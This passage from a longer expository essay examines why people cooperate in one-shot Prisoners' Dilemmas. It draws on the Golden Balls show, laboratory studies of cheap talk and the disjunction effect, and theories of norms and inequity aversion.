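Nick Corrigan, a contestant on *Golden Balls*, had noticed that people who promised to split often lost everything. In the final, he told his opponent, Ibrahim Hussein, that he was certain to steal, but would give Ibrahim half the money after the show if Ibrahim split. Ibrahim suggested that they both split instead, and Nick refused. Ibrahim said his father had taught him that a man who doesn't keep his word is worth nothing, and later called Nick an idiot. According to Nick, the argument went on for 45 minutes before editing. Ibrahim finally chose to split. Nick also split, and they took home £6,800 each. Radiolab's *The Golden Rule* (2014) includes recordings of the exchange and interviews with both men.

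Ibrahim told Radiolab that he had always meant to steal. He had never met his father, and thought he had got the speech from a film.

Nick's announcement could move even a selfish opponent. Let *s* be the probability, in Ibrahim's eyes, that Nick will steal, and *h* the probability that Nick would share the money after stealing it. As fractions of the jackpot, Ibrahim's expected payoffs are:

- Steal: 1 − *s*
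- Split: (1 − *s*)/2 + *sh*/2

Splitting is better for Ibrahim if *sh* > 1 − *s*, where *s* is the probability that Nick steals and *h* is the probability that he shares the money if he does. If Ibrahim is 90% sure that Nick will steal, he should split as long as he thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that Nick will pay him afterwards. If he is completely sure, any chance of being paid is enough, because stealing would bring him nothing. If he thinks Nick is as likely to split as to steal, no pledge to share can make splitting the better choice. Nick had to insist so stubbornly that he would steal because an ordinary promise to split would have lowered *s* and given Ibrahim more reason to steal.

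Nick's threat was also easier to believe than a promise would have been. If Ibrahim was going to split, a selfish Nick would do best by stealing, so the announcement was self-committing. The pledge to share afterwards was not self-committing, because a selfish Nick would have kept all £13,600. An opponent who knew this would have set *h* at zero. He would then have been indifferent between splitting and stealing, and might have split on a whim.

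In a strict Prisoners' Dilemma, that indifference disappears. Suppose Tanya announces that she will confess and then give Cinque half of her 5. If he is sure she will confess, he gets 1 by confessing too and expects 2.5*h* from silence, so silence is better only if he thinks the chance of her paying is above 40%. If he knows she is selfish, he will put that chance at zero and confess. In practice, the difference between the games can be very small. With a consolation prize of £1 each, Ibrahim would have needed only a 1-in-6,800 chance of being paid if he had been certain that Nick would steal. But such a small chance is enough only when P is barely above S, and players who know each other to be selfish will put the chance at zero. A contract that bound Nick to pay, unlike a promise, would raise S itself.

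Neither man behaved quite like a selfish player. Nick gave up £6,800 by splitting when he could have stolen. Ibrahim said he would rather both of them left with nothing than be embarrassed by a cheat, so P gave him more utility than S, and he presumably needed more than a slight hope that Nick would share the money. Brams and Mor (2019), in *How Lies Induced Cooperation in "Golden Balls"*, credit Nick's lie with producing cooperation, but they assume that he wanted to be honourable and would have kept his pledge to share. The trick depended on Ibrahim believing it was at least possible that Nick would keep it.

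### Why talk works in the laboratory

Experimenters have often found that people cooperate more when they can talk. According to Belot and colleagues, cooperation in laboratory versions of the one-shot game is often as low as 20 to 30%, but it is often well above 50% when players can communicate or are not anonymous. Van den Assem and colleagues cite a 1995 review by David Sally, which found that players cooperated more when the other player had made an explicit promise, even though the promise was not binding. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compares three simple games played with cheap talk, with information about what the opponent did in the previous round, and with neither. Talk and information each increased cooperation, though the size of the increase varied by game.

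These experiments allow talk in some sessions and forbid it in others, so they can test whether talk itself affects cooperation, and it does. The television data cannot show this because *Golden Balls* did not randomly prevent some finalists from talking. Perhaps the people who promised to split would have done so anyway. Van den Assem and colleagues avoid claiming that promises caused cooperation.

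Suppose that breaking a promise feels as bad as losing an amount *c*. A player who has promised to stay silent will do so if *c* is greater than the gain from confessing, which is 1 + *p* in the running example. Anyone whose *c* is greater than 2 will keep a promise however likely the other player is to stay silent. For a selfish player *c* is zero, so a promise makes no difference. Talk can therefore raise cooperation across a group without changing how its selfish members play.

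There is independent evidence that many people dislike breaking promises. Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer (2019), in *Promises, expectations, and social cooperation*, report experiments in which a feeling of duty was one motive for keeping promises. *Malleable Lies* (2019), another study of statements on a high-stakes game show, starts from the idea that people who plan to defect but dislike lying will choose words they can later defend as true. For example, a finalist who says "you can trust me" has not strictly promised to split. As this idea predicts, contestants whose statements were conditional or only implied an intention to cooperate were less likely to cooperate.

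A dislike of lying also predicts which words defectors will use, and researchers can check that prediction separately from the choice to cooperate, so *c* is more than a number that theorists add whenever somebody cooperates. But the simplest version of the idea, in which every lie feels equally bad, does not fit the shows very well. With a jackpot of £4,300 and an even chance that the opponent will split, a player would keep a promise to split only if breaking it felt worse than losing £1,075. With a jackpot of £43,000, it would have to feel worse than losing £10,750. If *c* were fixed, players should break promises much more often as the prize grows, yet Belot and colleagues found no clear relationship between prize size and lying. Perhaps breaking a promise feels worse when the player steals more. The answers to the Dutch presenter's question are harder to explain, because a fixed dislike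 of lying should have made some of the 19 people who said yes keep their word, but their answers did not predict what they did.

Farrell and Rabin suggest another explanation for the laboratory results, which is that at moderate stakes many people behave as if they were in a coordination game, wanting to cooperate only if the other player does. Talk would then help by reassuring them that the other player will cooperate, as it does in a stag hunt. The television contestants mostly showed no sign of this conditional cooperation, but they had to guess what their opponents would do from a few minutes of conversation, and many guessed badly.

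## When the other player is known to have cooperated

On the game shows, each contestant had to guess whether the opponent would split. A player who knows that the partner has already cooperated doesn't have to guess, and no amount of trust could make that player more certain. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume illustrated how such a player would behave with a story about two farmers. One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by harvesting together on both days, but neither feels any kindness for the other. The neighbour expects that if he helps today, the first farmer will see no reason to return the favour once his own corn is in. So each works alone, and both lose their harvests.

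Hume blamed a "want of mutual confidence and security". More confidence might get the neighbour to help today, but the first farmer still would not help tomorrow, because a selfish man gains nothing by returning help he has already received. The neighbour is therefore right to be suspicious. Hume's remedy was the promise, which he thought worked because people who break their word lose everyone's trust. Without that penalty, he argued, a promise would only declare an intention and give nobody a new motive to carry it out. The penalty comes in later dealings, so it cannot help two players who meet only once.

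### The game in sequence

Suppose Tanya has to choose first, and the jailer shows Cinque her choice before he makes his. Confessing still gives him a higher payoff whichever move she has made, so he confesses. Tanya can work this out before she moves, so she knows she will get 0 if she stays silent and 1 if she confesses. She therefore confesses too, and both players again get P. This backward induction takes only two steps, compared with a hundred in the repeated game.

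However, confessing is no longer a dominant move for Tanya. Cinque can now make his choice depend on hers, which gives him four possible plans. These are Tanya's payoffs against each:

| Cinque's plan | Tanya stays silent | Tanya confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent whatever she does | 3 | 5 |
| Confess whatever she does | 0 | 1 |
| Copy her | 3 | 1 |
| Do the opposite | 0 | 5 |

Confessing is better for Tanya against three of Cinque's four plans, but silence is better if he copies her. He could not copy her when they chose simultaneously, because he did not know what she had done. Cinque would like Tanya to expect him to copy her, since they would then get 3 each instead of 1. But once she has stayed silent, he gains 2 by confessing, so a selfish Cinque would abandon the plan. The only Nash equilibrium is for Tanya to confess and for Cinque to confess whatever she does.

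To reach this conclusion, Tanya has to know Cinque's payoffs and know that he will choose whatever gives him the higher payoff. Cinque needed the same knowledge about her in the simultaneous game where he got only 2 for confessing alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that kind of game a "common knowledge PD".

Suppose the first player is not sure that Cinque is selfish. She thinks he will copy her with probability *k* and will otherwise confess whatever she does. Her expected payoff is then 3*k* from silence and 1 from confession, so she should stay silent if *k* is above one third. In general, the threshold is (P − S)/(R − S). So even a selfish first player can have reason to stay silent, with no change in the payoffs, if she thinks he is likely enough to stay silent in return. But if she were certain that he would stay silent whatever she did, she would confess and collect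 5.

The claim that only payoffs can alter play is too strong when the second player sees the first player's choice before moving. The proof assumed that neither player's choice affects the other's. This still holds for the second player, because the first has already chosen, but the first player's choice can affect what the second does. If both players know each other to be selfish, both confess, but a selfish first player who doubts that the second is selfish may cooperate.

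### What people do when they know

Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, tested how knowing the opponent's move affects people's choices. In one of their games, a player who defected against a cooperator got 85 and the cooperator got 25. Two cooperators got 75 each, and two defectors got 30 each. According to Nasu and Maruyama (2026), in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, participants played a series of one-shot games, supposedly against a different student each time. They played each game in three versions. In one they were told that the opponent had defected, in another that the opponent had cooperated, and in the third they were told nothing about the opponent's move.

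Participants cooperated 3% of the time after learning that the opponent had defected, and 16% of the time after learning that the opponent had cooperated. So the great majority took the extra 10 points when they knew the opponent had cooperated, as selfish players would. Surprisingly, they cooperated more often, 37% of the time, when they did not know what the opponent had chosen.

The results conflict with the *sure-thing principle*, which the statistician Leonard Savage made an axiom of rational choice in 1954. Under this principle, someone who would prefer an option if they knew an event had happened, and also if they knew it had not, should prefer that option when they do not know. Tanya's argument by cases applies this principle.

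A participant who defects in both informed versions of a game but cooperates in the uninformed one breaks the principle. The three percentages set a minimum for how often this happened. Participants cooperated in at least one of the informed versions in at most 3 + 16 = 19% of the games, but they cooperated in the uninformed version in 37%. They must therefore have broken the principle in at least 37 − 19 = 18% of the games.

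Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, suggest that people may have a good reason for the same choice in each case, but a different one each time. Someone who does not know which case applies lacks a clear reason and may choose something else. In the dilemma, a player might confess out of greed if the partner stays silent, and in self-defence if the partner confesses. They found the same pattern with a gamble that was equally likely to win $200 or lose $100. After one play, 69% of people who knew they had won chose to play again, as did 59% of those who knew they had lost, but only 36% of those who did not yet know the result. The gamble has no partner to trust or betray, so at least part of the effect seems to come from a general reluctance to think through cases. In the dilemma, people may also feel that their own choice could somehow bring about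 the partner's, which Shafir and Tversky called "quasi-magical thinking".

A selfish player would still confess under uncertainty, since the gain from confessing with these payoffs is 5 + 5*p*.

### Weaker replications

The effect has been less clear in later experiments. Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang (2006), in *A Quantum Information Processing Explanation of Disjunction Effects*, compare their own results with those of the original experiment and two earlier replications. They report defection rates, which the table below converts to cooperation rates.

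| Experiment | Partner defected | Partner cooperated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 3% | 16% | 37% |
| Croson | 33% | 68% | 70% |
| Li and Taplin | 17% | 34% | 40% |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 9% | 16% | 34% |

Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, asked participants what they expected the other player to do instead of telling them. This makes the first two columns harder to interpret, because planning to cooperate may lead people to expect cooperation from others. Croson also found the effect in a game that was not a dilemma, which again suggests that the effect has little to do with temptation or betrayal.

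In the 2002 experiment by Li and Taplin, 40% of players cooperated when they did not know the other player's choice, a higher rate than in either version where they did know. This need not mean that anyone broke the sure-thing principle. The cooperation rates in the two informed versions add up to 51%, so everyone in the 40% could be someone who would cooperate in one informed version and defect in the other. The principle does not restrict what such a person does under uncertainty.

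Busemeyer and colleagues' own data do imply violations in at least some cases, though the minimum is only about 9%. Each of their 88 students at Indiana University played six versions of the dilemma three times for money, along with other games. The students knew that their opponents were computer programs, whereas Shafir and Tversky, like Li and Taplin, had deceived participants about playing against a computer. The order of the games may have exaggerated the effect. Each set of payoffs always appeared first without information about the other player's choice, so the students had had more practice by the time they saw the informed versions. If practice makes people defect more, it would account for some of the difference.

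The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but none of the four experiments found that people cooperated more when they knew their partner had cooperated than when they did not know their partner's choice.

### Quantum and classical explanations

Some psychologists have concluded that the original results violate not only Savage's principle but also the ordinary rules of probability. By the law of total probability, the rate of defection under uncertainty should be a weighted average of the rates when the other player's choice is known, 97% and 84%, but it was 63%. Busemeyer and colleagues borrowed the mathematics of quantum theory, in which two possibilities can interfere like waves and make an outcome less likely than either would alone. Their model gives defection rates of 88%, 81% and 69%, close to the 91%, 84% and 66% that they observed. But it has four adjustable numbers and only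 three rates to match, and they accept that they had too little data for a rigorous test. *How brains make decisions* (Yukalov and Sornette, 2014) also uses quantum mathematics, without supposing that the brain is a quantum object. In its theory, emotion competes with the calculation of utility, and reliable information weakens the influence of emotion.

Nasu and Maruyama show that classical probability is enough to explain the results. The weighted average treats every uninformed participant as certain of what the opponent will do, but most are presumably unsure. Suppose a tenth of these participants are certain of defection and defect 97% of the time, and another tenth are certain of cooperation and defect 84% of the time. If the remaining 80% are unsure and 56% of them defect, the overall rate of defection is 63%, which is consistent with the laws of probability.

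Nasu and Maruyama prove that a model of this kind can reproduce any three rates strictly between zero and one. This refutes the argument that the results require quantum probability. It also means that the three rates cannot test the classical model, since the model would fit any such rates. The model does not make the participants' choices any more rational, because it allows unsure people to defect less often than people who are certain, whereas a selfish player would defect at every level of certainty.

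### Prisoners and students

In a real sequential game, the second player responds to a person who has already taken a risk. In *Prisoners and their dilemma*, Khadjavi and Lange (2013) had female prisoners and female students play both the simultaneous and the sequential game. The participants were 90 inmates at the women's prison in Vechta, Germany, who played on 14 June 2012, and 92 students, who played in a laboratory (Improbable Research, *The Prisoner's Dilemma, with real prisoners*, 2013). The inmates played for coffee and cigarettes, and the students for cash worth the same amount, according to Reason's *Study: Actual Prisoners Better Than You at Solving Prisoner's Dilemma*.

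In the simultaneous game, 55% of the inmates cooperated, compared with 37% of the students. In the sequential game, 63% of the students cooperated when they moved first, while the inmates' rate stayed roughly the same. Inmates and students behaved alike when they moved second. About 60% cooperated if the first player had cooperated, and all but one participant defected if the first player had defected.

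The main differences in cooperation between prisoners and students were significant only at the 10% level, instead of the usual 5%, as the psychologist Tania Lombrozo points out in WBAA's *The 'Prisoner's Dilemma' Tests Women In And Out Of Jail*. Newspapers emphasised that prisoners cooperate more, but the difference disappears if the simultaneous choices and the first moves are averaged together. The second movers' behaviour is better evidence, because it was the same in both groups and does not depend on this comparison.

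It also makes the first movers' cooperation ambiguous. In the running example, a first player whose partner has a 60% chance of staying silent in return expects a payoff of 1.8 from staying silent and only about 1 from confessing. An entirely selfish person who guessed this would stay silent. The rise among the students from 37% to 63% could therefore reflect selfish calculation, kindness or both. In experiments where the same people play both roles, those who defect as first movers are also more likely to exploit a cooperative partner as second movers. They may care less about the partner, or they may expect others to behave as they would themselves.

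### Players who do not know their place in line

The last player in a sequence has nobody left to influence, so backward induction starts there. In 2019, Gallice and Monzón showed that selfish players might cooperate in a single game if none of them could be sure of being last. Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta tested this idea with groups of five in *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025).

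The five players choose one after another, and each then receives the payoffs from a separate Prisoners' Dilemma with each of the other four. In each pairing, both players get 1 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect, and a lone defector gets 1 + *g*. Players see how many of the two people immediately before them cooperated. Suppose everyone cooperates unless they see a defection. A player who sees two cooperators could be third, fourth or fifth. If she cooperates, so does everyone after her, and she gets 4. If she defects, everyone after her defects too, and she gets 1 + *g* from each of the two, three or four players before her. That averages 3(1 + *g*), so she does at least as well by cooperating if *g* is no more than one third. If she knew she was fifth, she would defect and get 4(1 + *g*).

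This is cooperation among selfish players without any change in the payoffs of the individual games, and it is possible because each player's choice affects those of later players. But it works only when the temptation is fairly small. For *n* players who each see *m* predecessors, the condition is

*g* ≤ 1 − 2*m*/(*n* + *m* − 1)

The right-hand side is always less than 1. In the running example, *g* is (T − R)/(R − P) = 1, so the rule would fail in a line of any length. The rule cannot help two prisoners either, because a prisoner who sees the other's choice knows he is last.

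Anwar and colleagues found that most participants free-rode, defecting to profit from others' cooperation. Around 30% behaved as the theory predicts, and most of the rest showed some concern for others. The free-riders may still have been reasoning well, because defecting is the best reply for a player who expects the others to defect whatever they see. The theory therefore depends on players trusting each other to follow the rule. Two of the researchers had earlier run an experiment with a public goods game, in which people contribute to a common fund. About 25% of those participants behaved as the theory predicts, but only a small minority free-rode.

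### Second movers who return cooperation

A second player who stays silent after seeing the partner's silence gives up T − R for certain. Neither fear of betrayal nor hope of influencing the partner or gaining a later reward can explain this. Unless such players have misunderstood the game, they care about something besides their own material payoff, so they are not selfish in the sense the dominance argument requires, and their behaviour does not refute that argument.

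Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain most of this cooperation. If players in the German experiment had cooperated by mistake, some would have done so after a defection, but almost nobody did. In Shafir and Tversky's game, players gave up 10 points by cooperating with a cooperator and only 5 by cooperating with a defector, yet they cooperated more often with cooperators. However, students in Busemeyer and colleagues' experiment cooperated with a cooperative computer program 16% of the time, the same rate as in the original experiment, even though they gave up money and no person benefited. Some returned cooperation may therefore be a habit from dealing with people. This makes a rate of 16% poor evidence of concern for the partner, though habit is less likely to explain a rate of 60%.

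Plain generosity does not fit the German results either. Suppose Cinque values each unit of Tanya's payoff at a fraction *w* of a unit of his own. If she has stayed silent, his utility is 3 + 3*w* from silence and 5 from confession, so he stays silent if *w* is above two thirds. If she has confessed, his utility is 5*w* from silence and 1 + *w* from confession, so he stays silent if *w* is above one quarter. Anyone generous enough to stay silent in the first case would therefore also stay silent in the second. The second movers in Germany returned cooperation but almost never cooperated after a defection, so their concern for the partner must have depended on what the partner had done or on how the payoffs compared. Which of the two it depended on affects how a norm could work.

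The disjunction effect is a bigger problem for predicting behaviour from the argument. The participants who broke the sure-thing principle defected whenever they knew the opponent's move and cooperated only when they did not. The proof is still correct that defecting would have earned them more, but they did not infer from the two known cases that defecting was also better when the move was unknown.

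## A norm against confessing

In the German experiment with prisoners and students, second players often cooperated with someone who had cooperated and almost never with someone who had defected. A norm could produce this pattern. Suppose thieves in Tanya and Cinque's city have a rule against informing on a partner who keeps quiet, but not on one who talks. Each prisoner might use the rule to predict what the other will do, mind breaking it, or follow it out of habit without working out what they might lose.

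### A norm as information

If Tanya learns that 95% of local thieves obey the rule, and she has no reason to think Cinque is unusual, she should put *p* at 0.95. Her gain from confessing, 1 + *p*, is then 1.95. For a selfish player, a widely obeyed norm is only evidence that the partner will stay silent, and that makes confessing more profitable.

In many other games, this information is all people need. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) argues that fairness norms help people choose among several equilibria, such as when they decide who goes through a door first, how to pass each other in a narrow corridor or whose turn it is to wash the dishes. If everyone in a building keeps left in the corridor, a newcomer who learns this will want to keep left too. The Prisoners' Dilemma has only one equilibrium, so there is nothing for a norm to select. Binmore finds it no more puzzling that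 rational players fail to cooperate in it than that a strong swimmer drowns when his feet are set in concrete.

On this account, norms of cooperation survive because people meet again. Andreozzi (2022), in *Ken Binmore*, quotes Binmore recalling that, as a boy, he wondered why the shopkeeper handed over the sweets after taking his money. If the shopkeeper had cheated him, the boy would have told everyone, and the shop would have lost far more than the price of the sweets. The shopkeeper may have sincerely believed that honesty was right, without calculating any of this, but the threat of losing customers explains why shopkeepers keep believing it. Two prisoners who will never deal with anyone again face no such threat.

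According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, however, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used game theory in 1977 to show that norms solve problems of the Prisoners' Dilemma type. Her claim need not contradict Binmore's if such norms do more than inform people. Lahno surveys theories that treat norms as ways of selecting an equilibrium in *Norms as Equilibria*, and doubts that a pure theory of rational choice can explain why norms motivate people.

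### Minding the breach

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri agrees that a norm of cooperation cannot be an equilibrium between players with the usual Prisoners' Dilemma preferences. But she argues that the norm turns the dilemma into a different game for people who follow it. In *The Rules We Live By* (Bicchieri, 2006), the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, she explains that people follow a social norm because they prefer to conform as long as enough others conform and expect them to do the same. Someone who would refuse to inform on anybody, whatever other thieves did, is following a moral principle rather than a social norm.

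Bicchieri expresses this as a formula for utility:

utility = material payoff − *k* × (the largest loss that a breach causes to anyone but the person committing it)

The number *k*, which is zero or more, is the player's sensitivity to the norm. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, the norm requires a player to stay silent if the partner does, and doesn't apply if the partner confesses. Nobody breaks it when both confess. If Tanya alone confesses, her breach costs Cinque R − S, because he would have received R if she had stayed silent. The four utilities are therefore:

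- Both silent: R
- Both confess: P
- Confessing alone: T − *k*(R − S)
- Silent alone: S − *k*(R − S)

The penalty appears in the last line because Bicchieri assumes that people who are sensitive to a norm dislike being the victim of a breach as well as committing one. In the running example, R − S is 3, which gives these values:

| *k* | Both silent | Confessing alone | Both confess | Silent alone | Trust needed for silence |
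|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −3 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 | −6 | 0.64 |

When *k* is zero, the penalties vanish and the original dilemma returns. A small *k* makes no difference to play either. Until *k* exceeds (T − R)/(R − S), which is two thirds here, Tanya would regret betraying a silent partner but would do it anyway. Above that value, the prisoners are in an assurance game, and Tanya stays silent if

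*p* ≥ (1 + 3*k*)/(6*k* − 1)

As *k* grows, the trust she needs falls towards one half but never reaches it, because a player who cares more about the norm also suffers more from being betrayed. In an example with payoffs of 4, 2, 1 and 0 and a *k* of 2, Bicchieri concludes that a norm follower should cooperate if the chance of meeting another one is above one half. With those numbers, the chance has to be at least 5/7.

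*Social norms and cooperation* reaches a similar conclusion using a theory in which players' utility depends directly on their beliefs. It finds that a strong enough preference for complying with a norm makes cooperation an equilibrium in a one-shot dilemma without communication or sanctions, and that a weaker preference can still lead to cooperation some of the time.

Some people go to great trouble to avoid having to break a norm. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who repaired their leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would have to return. A person with a *k* of zero and nothing to fear would have accepted the help and never repaid it. But the Ik lived among their neighbours and may have feared what would happen if they didn't repay. Bicchieri gives three motives for obeying norms: fear of punishment,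 a wish to please others, and a belief that their expectations are reasonable. In a single anonymous game, only the last of these can lead someone to obey the norm. A norm backed by punishment can change the material payoffs, as a law can.

Someone might also stay silent out of kindness, and Bicchieri proposes a way to tell kindness from norm-following. People who cooperate when they expect cooperation are told that the other player will move next and must do the opposite of whatever they do, so one of the two is certain to be betrayed. A kind person would rather be the victim, at least if they lose little by it. A norm follower who isn't also kind would rather confess, because the formula subtracts the same penalty from both outcomes and confessing still brings 5 more than silence.

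### Disliking unequal payoffs

Second players in Germany may instead have cared about how their payoffs compared with the first players'. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a theory of *inequity aversion*, in which a player loses *α* for every unit they get less than the other player and *β* for every unit they get more. Confessing alone is then worth T − *β*(T − S), and staying silent alone is worth S − *α*(T − S).

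If Tanya knows that Cinque will stay silent, she gets 3 by staying silent and 5 − 5*β* by confessing. She stays silent if *β* is at least (T − R)/(T − S), which is 0.4. If both players have a *β* at least this high, mutual silence is an equilibrium. Now suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.6, and Tanya believes Cinque will stay silent with probability *p*. Confessing alone is worth 2 to her and staying silent alone is worth −3, so her expected utility is 6*p* − 3 from silence and 1 + *p* from confessing. She stays silent only if *p* is at least 0.8.

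The two friends discussed earlier, who felt guilty about betraying a silent partner, needed a *p* of only one half. They had a *β* of 0.6 but an *α* of zero. Tanya needs more trust than they did because she also resents being left behind.

With both weights at 0.6, Tanya also has the same utilities as a norm follower with a *k* of 1. Experimenters could not tell from her choices in this game which she is, even though a norm follower cares about what her partner did and an inequity-averse player cares only about the amounts. Both theories also explain why second players returned cooperation but not defection. To tell the theories apart, experimenters need games with different payoffs.

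Inequity aversion makes the awkward prediction that players can cooperate in equilibrium only if each does so at least half the time. Belot and colleagues proved this for every symmetric two-move game whose money payoffs form a Prisoners' Dilemma, assuming people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. The payoffs are unequal whenever the players choose differently. A player who didn't care about money, and disliked being ahead exactly as much as being behind, would therefore make whichever choice the other is more likely to make, and would cooperate only if the other did so at least half the time. If the player also cares about money, or minds being behind more than being ahead, the other must be even more likely to cooperate.

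A further assumption raises the minimum proportion of sharers from one half to two thirds. Suppose at least half the contestants on the Dutch game show would rather take the whole prize than see both players get nothing, so their *β* is at most 1. Contestants with the highest *β* are the most willing to share, and at least half of all contestants must share, so the most reluctant sharer has a *β* of at most 1. If *α* and *β* are both 1, grabbing is worth nothing to this person, because the guilt cancels out the prize. Sharing is worth half the prize if the opponent shares, but if the opponent grabs, the resentment is as bad as losing the whole prize. Sharing is therefore worthwhile only if the opponent shares at least two thirds of the time. The argument can be repeated with this higher minimum. If more than a third of contestants have a *β* below one half, nobody shares in equilibrium.

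Only 43% of the finalists shared. Belot and colleagues estimated each player's probability of sharing and found that both players' probabilities exceeded one half in 7% of episodes. For all pairs but one, they could statistically reject that both probabilities were above two thirds. This is strong evidence against explaining the show as an equilibrium among inequity-averse players. It is weaker evidence against the motive itself, because players in equilibrium have correct beliefs about each other, and a finalist who disliked inequality might have shared after wrongly expecting the opponent to share.

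### Acting against one's own preferences

The economist Amartya Sen thought people might cooperate in a Prisoners' Dilemma while still preferring the outcome in which they alone confess. They could act *as if* they had the preferences of an assurance game. As Peacock explains in *Conclusion*, Sen stressed that when both players follow such a moral rule, they do better even by their true preferences. If Tanya and Cinque both act as though confessing alone were worth 2, and each trusts the other enough, both stay silent and get 3 instead of 1.

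However, Tanya must still decide whether to pretend. Pretending means staying silent, and a selfish player will not do that as long as her decision cannot affect Cinque's.

Sen's argument describes people who can make what he called a *commitment*, which can mean following a rule even when it does not serve their own goals. Such a person could cooperate even if neither the material payoffs nor the utilities changed. The dominance argument does not cover this case, because it assumes that players choose whatever gives them the higher payoff. Sen's argument therefore does not prove that selfish people should cooperate.

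### Whether the claim is true by definition

Lehtinen (2011) reports in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* that Binmore thinks Sen's commitment belongs in the payoffs. If Tanya's sense of duty leads her to stay silent, a theorist who leaves it out has written down the wrong game. This is a reasonable demand, since otherwise a critic could refute any analysis by mentioning a motive the table omitted. But it could also make the claim about selfish players empty, because any norm that worked would count as a change in the payoffs.

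Binmore goes further and treats payoffs as a record of choices, which economists call *revealed preference*. To fill in Cinque's payoffs, a theorist asks what he would do if he knew Tanya had stayed silent. If he would confess, the theorist gives him a larger number for confessing alone than for mutual silence. If he would still confess knowing that she had confessed, the theorist makes P larger than S. Cinque would evidently confess in both cases, so if he is consistent, he will also confess when he doesn't know Tanya's move. The theorist chose the numbers to fit Cinque's choices, so they don't explain why he confesses.

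On this reading, no consistent player, selfish or not, can cooperate in a true Prisoners' Dilemma. If a saint stayed silent, that would only show that the game was not a Prisoners' Dilemma. This helps to explain why Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, calls the analysis of the game "trivial". It also means that a prosecutor cannot use the analysis to predict which prisoners will confess.

Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, objects that behaviour cannot define preferences, and uses the dilemma as a counterexample. Tanya prefers the outcomes in which Cinque stays silent, but she cannot choose his move. Her choices in the game therefore cannot reveal that she prefers mutual silence (R) to mutual confession (P), and without that preference there is no dilemma. If both players liked mutual confession best, they would still confess, but they would have nothing to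 regret.

A theorist could try offering her a choice outside the game, between a short sentence for both prisoners and a longer one for both. But even choices like this can't reveal some preferences. Lehtinen borrows an example from Hausman in which Darcy must decide whether to propose to Elizabeth. He would rather she accepted than refused, but no choice of his could show this, because he wants her to be the one who decides.

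Lehtinen also denies that confession follows by definition even when the payoffs are those of a Prisoners' Dilemma. Dominance is a compelling principle, but people can violate it. The participants who violated the sure-thing principle in Shafir and Tversky's experiment had these payoffs, judging by Binmore's two questions, yet they cooperated. Binmore could reply that inconsistent people have no utility function to put in the payoff table. That reply would preserve the definition but exclude many real players.

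The claim avoids most of these difficulties if its payoffs are material. A norm that leaves the money and the prison sentences unchanged cannot keep a selfish player silent in a one-shot game. This conditional claim follows from the dominance argument, so no experiment could refute it. But an experimenter can identify selfish people by their behaviour in another task, then see whether they confess. "Unless the payoffs change" also has a definite meaning on this reading, because a penalty for guilt no longer counts as a change in the payoffs and instead means that the player was not selfish.

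Explanations of cooperation that rely on *k* or *β* need the same kind of check. If a theorist infers a high *k* from Tanya's silence, that *k* cannot also explain why she stayed silent. Lehtinen reports Binmore's complaint that utility functions fitted to inexperienced players fail to predict what the same people do after practice or in other games. Bicchieri's theory can at least be tested directly, because people who follow a norm should stop cooperating when an experimenter leads them to expect that others will break it.

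### Why people cooperate in a single game

Schneider and Shields (2022), in *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared several possible motives. In an earlier experiment by Gary Charness and colleagues, a lone defector got 7 and the cooperator got 1, while the experimenters varied the payoff for mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose from about 23% when that payoff was 3 to 60% when it was 6. Charness and colleagues concluded that people care about the two players' total earnings. But both players always earned the same from mutual cooperation, so people who disliked inequality, or wanted to help whoever was worse off, would have behaved the same way.

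Schneider and Shields therefore added games in which mutual cooperation paid the players different amounts. Participants played six games in every role, both simultaneously and in sequence, and learned the results only after making all their decisions. The most useful comparison is between a game in which mutual cooperation paid both players 4 and one in which it paid the first player 4 and the second player 6. Someone in the first player's position who cared about the total payoff should cooperate more in the unequal game. Someone who cared about the worse-off player should cooperate equally in both, since the lower payoff is 4 either way. Someone who disliked inequality should cooperate less in the unequal game, and Schneider and Shields did find less cooperation there when the players moved simultaneously.

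The result also counts against the simplest version of a norm of cooperation. Under Bicchieri's formula, betraying a partner who would otherwise have received 6 is a worse breach than betraying one who would have received 4, because the partner loses 5 instead of 3. A norm follower with the same beliefs about the partner in both games should therefore have cooperated more in the unequal one. Beliefs probably do not explain the difference, because players in the second position cooperated at almost the same rate in both games, 34.7% in the equal one and 36% in the unequal one. A norm of equal sharing would fit better, but in this experiment it would be hard to distinguish from a dislike of inequality.

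Even so, the evidence for inequity aversion is mixed. The cooperation rate in the equal game was 34.7%, well below the 50% that Belot and colleagues' rule requires. Schneider and Shields found that participants' beliefs about others were related to their own social preferences. If fair-minded people expected others to be fair-minded too, they could have been optimistic enough to cooperate even though most potential partners would defect. Their beliefs would then have been wrong, so they would not have been in equilibrium. Participants' preferences were also consistent between the dilemma and a separate task in which they divided money with someone who had no say. This independent check helps keep the explanation from being circular.

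Gächter and colleagues' finding that cooperation increases with R − P fits a concern for the partner or for the total more easily than a dislike of inequality. Suppose R − P grows by 1 while T − R and P − S stay the same. The gap between T and S then also grows by 1, so a lone defector is further ahead and a lone cooperator further behind. For an inequity-averse player, this makes silence more attractive only if *pβ* is greater than (1 − *p*)*α*. If the two weights are equal, *p* must be above one half, as it must for a norm follower with any positive *k*. For someone who puts some weight on the partner's payoff, the change makes silence more attractive whatever the value of *p*. Schneider and Shields' unequal games, however, favour a dislike of inequality. People may well differ, or give weight to both.

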